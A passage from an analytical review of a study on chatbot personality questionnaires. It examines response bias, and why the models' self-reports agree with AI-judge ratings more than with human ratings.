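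The self-reports' failure on Guardedness is more informative, because the human averages were more reliable for this factor than for any other, and human and judge ratings agreed best on it (0.63). The models therefore differed clearly enough for a good questionnaire to detect. Yet models that described themselves as more guarded had a slight tendency to be rated less guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

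The choice of requests may partly explain the weak agreement between self-reports and human ratings of caution. The averages include all 20 requests, and some, such as a question about when the Roman Empire fell, give a model little reason to show caution. On the four requests written to test caution, self-reports and human ratings correlated at 0.35, but the interval ran from −0.05 to 0.62. Counting refusal phrases such as "I can't" didn't clarify the result, because models that used more of them got lower human ratings for guardedness.

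### The final scales all lean one way

The gap may also come from a lean towards agreement, a possibility Contreras treats only briefly. About half of the original statements were reverse-keyed to protect against response bias, but the factor analysis undid this protection. In the final scoring key, every statement for Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity is scored forward, and every statement for Responsiveness and Deference is scored in reverse. By Meyer and colleagues' formula, a lean towards agreement therefore raises the first three scores by its full amount and lowers the other two by the same amount. Meyer and colleagues found that this is why models produce high alphas on one-sided questionnaires.

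These models also answered the BFI-44, and their answers show the bias. Alpha for extraversion was 0.17 with all eight items and 0.93 with only the five forward-keyed ones. Contreras then used only the forward-keyed items, which makes the scale look reliable but leaves the bias in the score.

Some of the new items also seem to measure a tendency to agree. A model lowers its Responsiveness score if it agrees that it follows instructions "exactly as stated", but also if it agrees that it treats them as "a starting point rather than a fixed specification". Gemma 3 27B had the lowest Responsiveness score (1.49) and the highest Verbosity score (4.35), as we would expect from a model that agrees with almost everything.

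The correlations between the scales also suggest a response bias. Across the 25 models, the three strongest were 0.43 between Responsiveness and Deference, −0.63 between Responsiveness and Boldness, and −0.64 between Deference and Guardedness. All three have the sign that such a bias would produce. The other seven were weak, so bias can't be the full explanation.

Contreras reports gaps of at most 0.22 between forward and reverse items within a factor. If the items were split by their original keys, these small gaps are little evidence against bias, because both groups now count in the same direction and a bias would shift them equally.

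If response bias is behind much of the variation, the self-reports would mostly record how readily a model agrees with statements, which is not what the raters were judging. They may fail for that reason rather than because models lack self-knowledge. Results from the 60 scenarios fit this explanation. In each scenario, the model chose one of four possible replies, shown in random order, so a tendency to agree could not affect its score. Scores from the scenarios and the statements, both forms of self-report, were practically unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07 for the same tendencies.

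The label on a scale can mislead too. All 25 models scored low on Deference, between 1.01 and 1.98, but they did so by agreeing with 26 mostly flattering statements, such as that they match the length of a reply to the complexity of the question, not by denying that they are deferential. Raters judged whether a reply deferred to the user, so a strong correlation between their ratings and this scale would be surprising.

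Contreras is right that the gap can't come from borrowed human vocabulary. Testing whether it comes from response bias would take a version of the questionnaire with each scale balanced after the factor analysis, and nobody has published one.

### When judges agree with the self-report and people do not

For anyone who uses judges, the most important result is that self-reports of Responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at 0.18 with the human ratings, although humans and judges agreed with each other at 0.59. The self-reports and the judges' ratings may share an error that the human ratings don't have.

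To test this, Contreras asks whether the three correlations could arise if all three measures reflected nothing but the same trait. Call the correlation of each measure with the trait s for the self-reports, h for the humans and j for the judges, and assume that none of them is negative. If the trait is the only thing the measures have in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with the trait:

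self-report and humans = s·h

self-report and judges = s·j

humans and judges = h·j

Multiplying the last two gives s·h·j². Since j² can't be larger than 1, this product can't be larger than s·h. The correlation between self-reports and humans must therefore be at least as large as the product of the other two:

s·h ≥ (s·j)(h·j)

The right-hand side is 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, but the observed correlation on the left is only 0.18. If we take these figures at face value, the measures must share something besides the trait.

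With only 25 models, the correlations are imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with true values from about −0.23 to 0.54, a range that includes 0.31. When Contreras estimated the uncertainty in all three correlations together, the shortfall was 0.14, but the 95% interval ran from a shortfall of 0.36 to a surplus of 0.07, so a single shared trait remains possible.

A less demanding test checks only whether self-reports correlate more strongly with the judges' ratings than with the human ratings. Its p-value was 0.042, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five factors. The comparison also favours the judges, who rated nearly all of the roughly 100 replies from each model, while people rated about a dozen. Averages over more replies are less noisy, so they correlate more strongly with other measures. Correcting for noise raises the correlation between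 self-reports and human ratings from 0.18 to 0.26, which closes part of the gap but not most of it.

An earlier version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.04 between self-reports and human ratings and drew a much stronger conclusion, calling the pattern "mathematically incompatible" with a single factor. That analysis scored 11 of the 29 Responsiveness statements in the wrong direction, an error that can spoil any questionnaire with reverse-keyed items. For Guardedness, the faulty score correlated at −0.42 with the correct one. In the current version, from October 2026, Contreras discloses the error and calls the pattern suggestive.

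The appendix's scores for each model don't reproduce the published correlations for Responsiveness. Calculated from those scores, self-reports and judges correlate at about 0.24 instead of 0.53, and humans and judges at about 0.10 instead of 0.59. The appendix may use a different averaging method, but someone should resolve the discrepancy before others build on the result.

If the shared error is real, its source is unclear. The earlier version attributed it to formatting and enthusiasm. The newer analysis makes that less likely, because controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the correlation between self-reports and judges from 0.53 to 0.67. Contreras now suspects that training has given models a common idea of how a helpful assistant sounds, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. General capability could also explain the correlation.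 Meyer and colleagues found less response bias in more capable models, and on this scale less agreement with the statements means a higher score. If judges also prefer the replies of capable models, capability alone would make self-reports and judges' ratings correlate.

### Checking a questionnaire against a judge alone

Even a possible shared error matters, because many researchers have no human ratings. If a developer gave 25 chatbots a questionnaire, had an AI judge rate their replies and found a correlation of 0.53 between the two sets of scores, that would normally count as good evidence of validity. It is higher than most correlations psychologists find between people's self-ratings and their behaviour.

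An invented example shows how the correlation could arise. Say that self-reports correlate at 0.25 with the trait and at 0.60 with an assistant-like style that is unrelated to the trait. The judge's ratings correlate at 0.80 with the trait and at 0.50 with the style, and human ratings correlate at 0.75 with the trait and not at all with the style. The correlation between two measures is then the sum of the products:

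self-report and judge = 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.50

self-report and humans = 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19

humans and judge = 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

These figures are close to the published ones. The judge in this example is fairly accurate and the questionnaire is poor. But the developer sees only the 0.50, more than half of which comes from the style, and concludes that both work.

Detecting this problem, like other errors that judges share, requires human ratings of enough models. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 takes about 50 models, twice as many as in this study, and models from the same developer provide less evidence because they share training data and methods.

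The same doubt applies to some of the evidence from judged questionnaires, such as the agreement Zhang and colleagues found between their simulators' numerical self-reports and the judged answers. Their multiple-choice scenarios are less prone to this error because they involve no judge.

Instead of asking models to describe themselves, researchers can have people check a judge's verdicts on the models' replies. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues do this for a public ranking of models in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. Some of the benchmark's subject matter, such as emotional support, overlaps with what people mean by a chatbot's character, though it is not a personality test. It breaks such broad qualities down into 809 specific behaviours, each labelled as desirable or undesirable. A judge reads simulated multi-turn conversations and decides whether the model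 showed the behaviour. Testing ten models took 48,540 conversations.

When experts reviewed some of the judge's decisions, the majority of them agreed with it in 83.3% of cases (a kappa of 0.667). This is a much better reason to trust the judge than agreement with a self-report, but it applies to concrete behaviours. In Contreras's data, human and judge ratings of single replies correlated at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, so people need to check a judge separately on each quality it rates.
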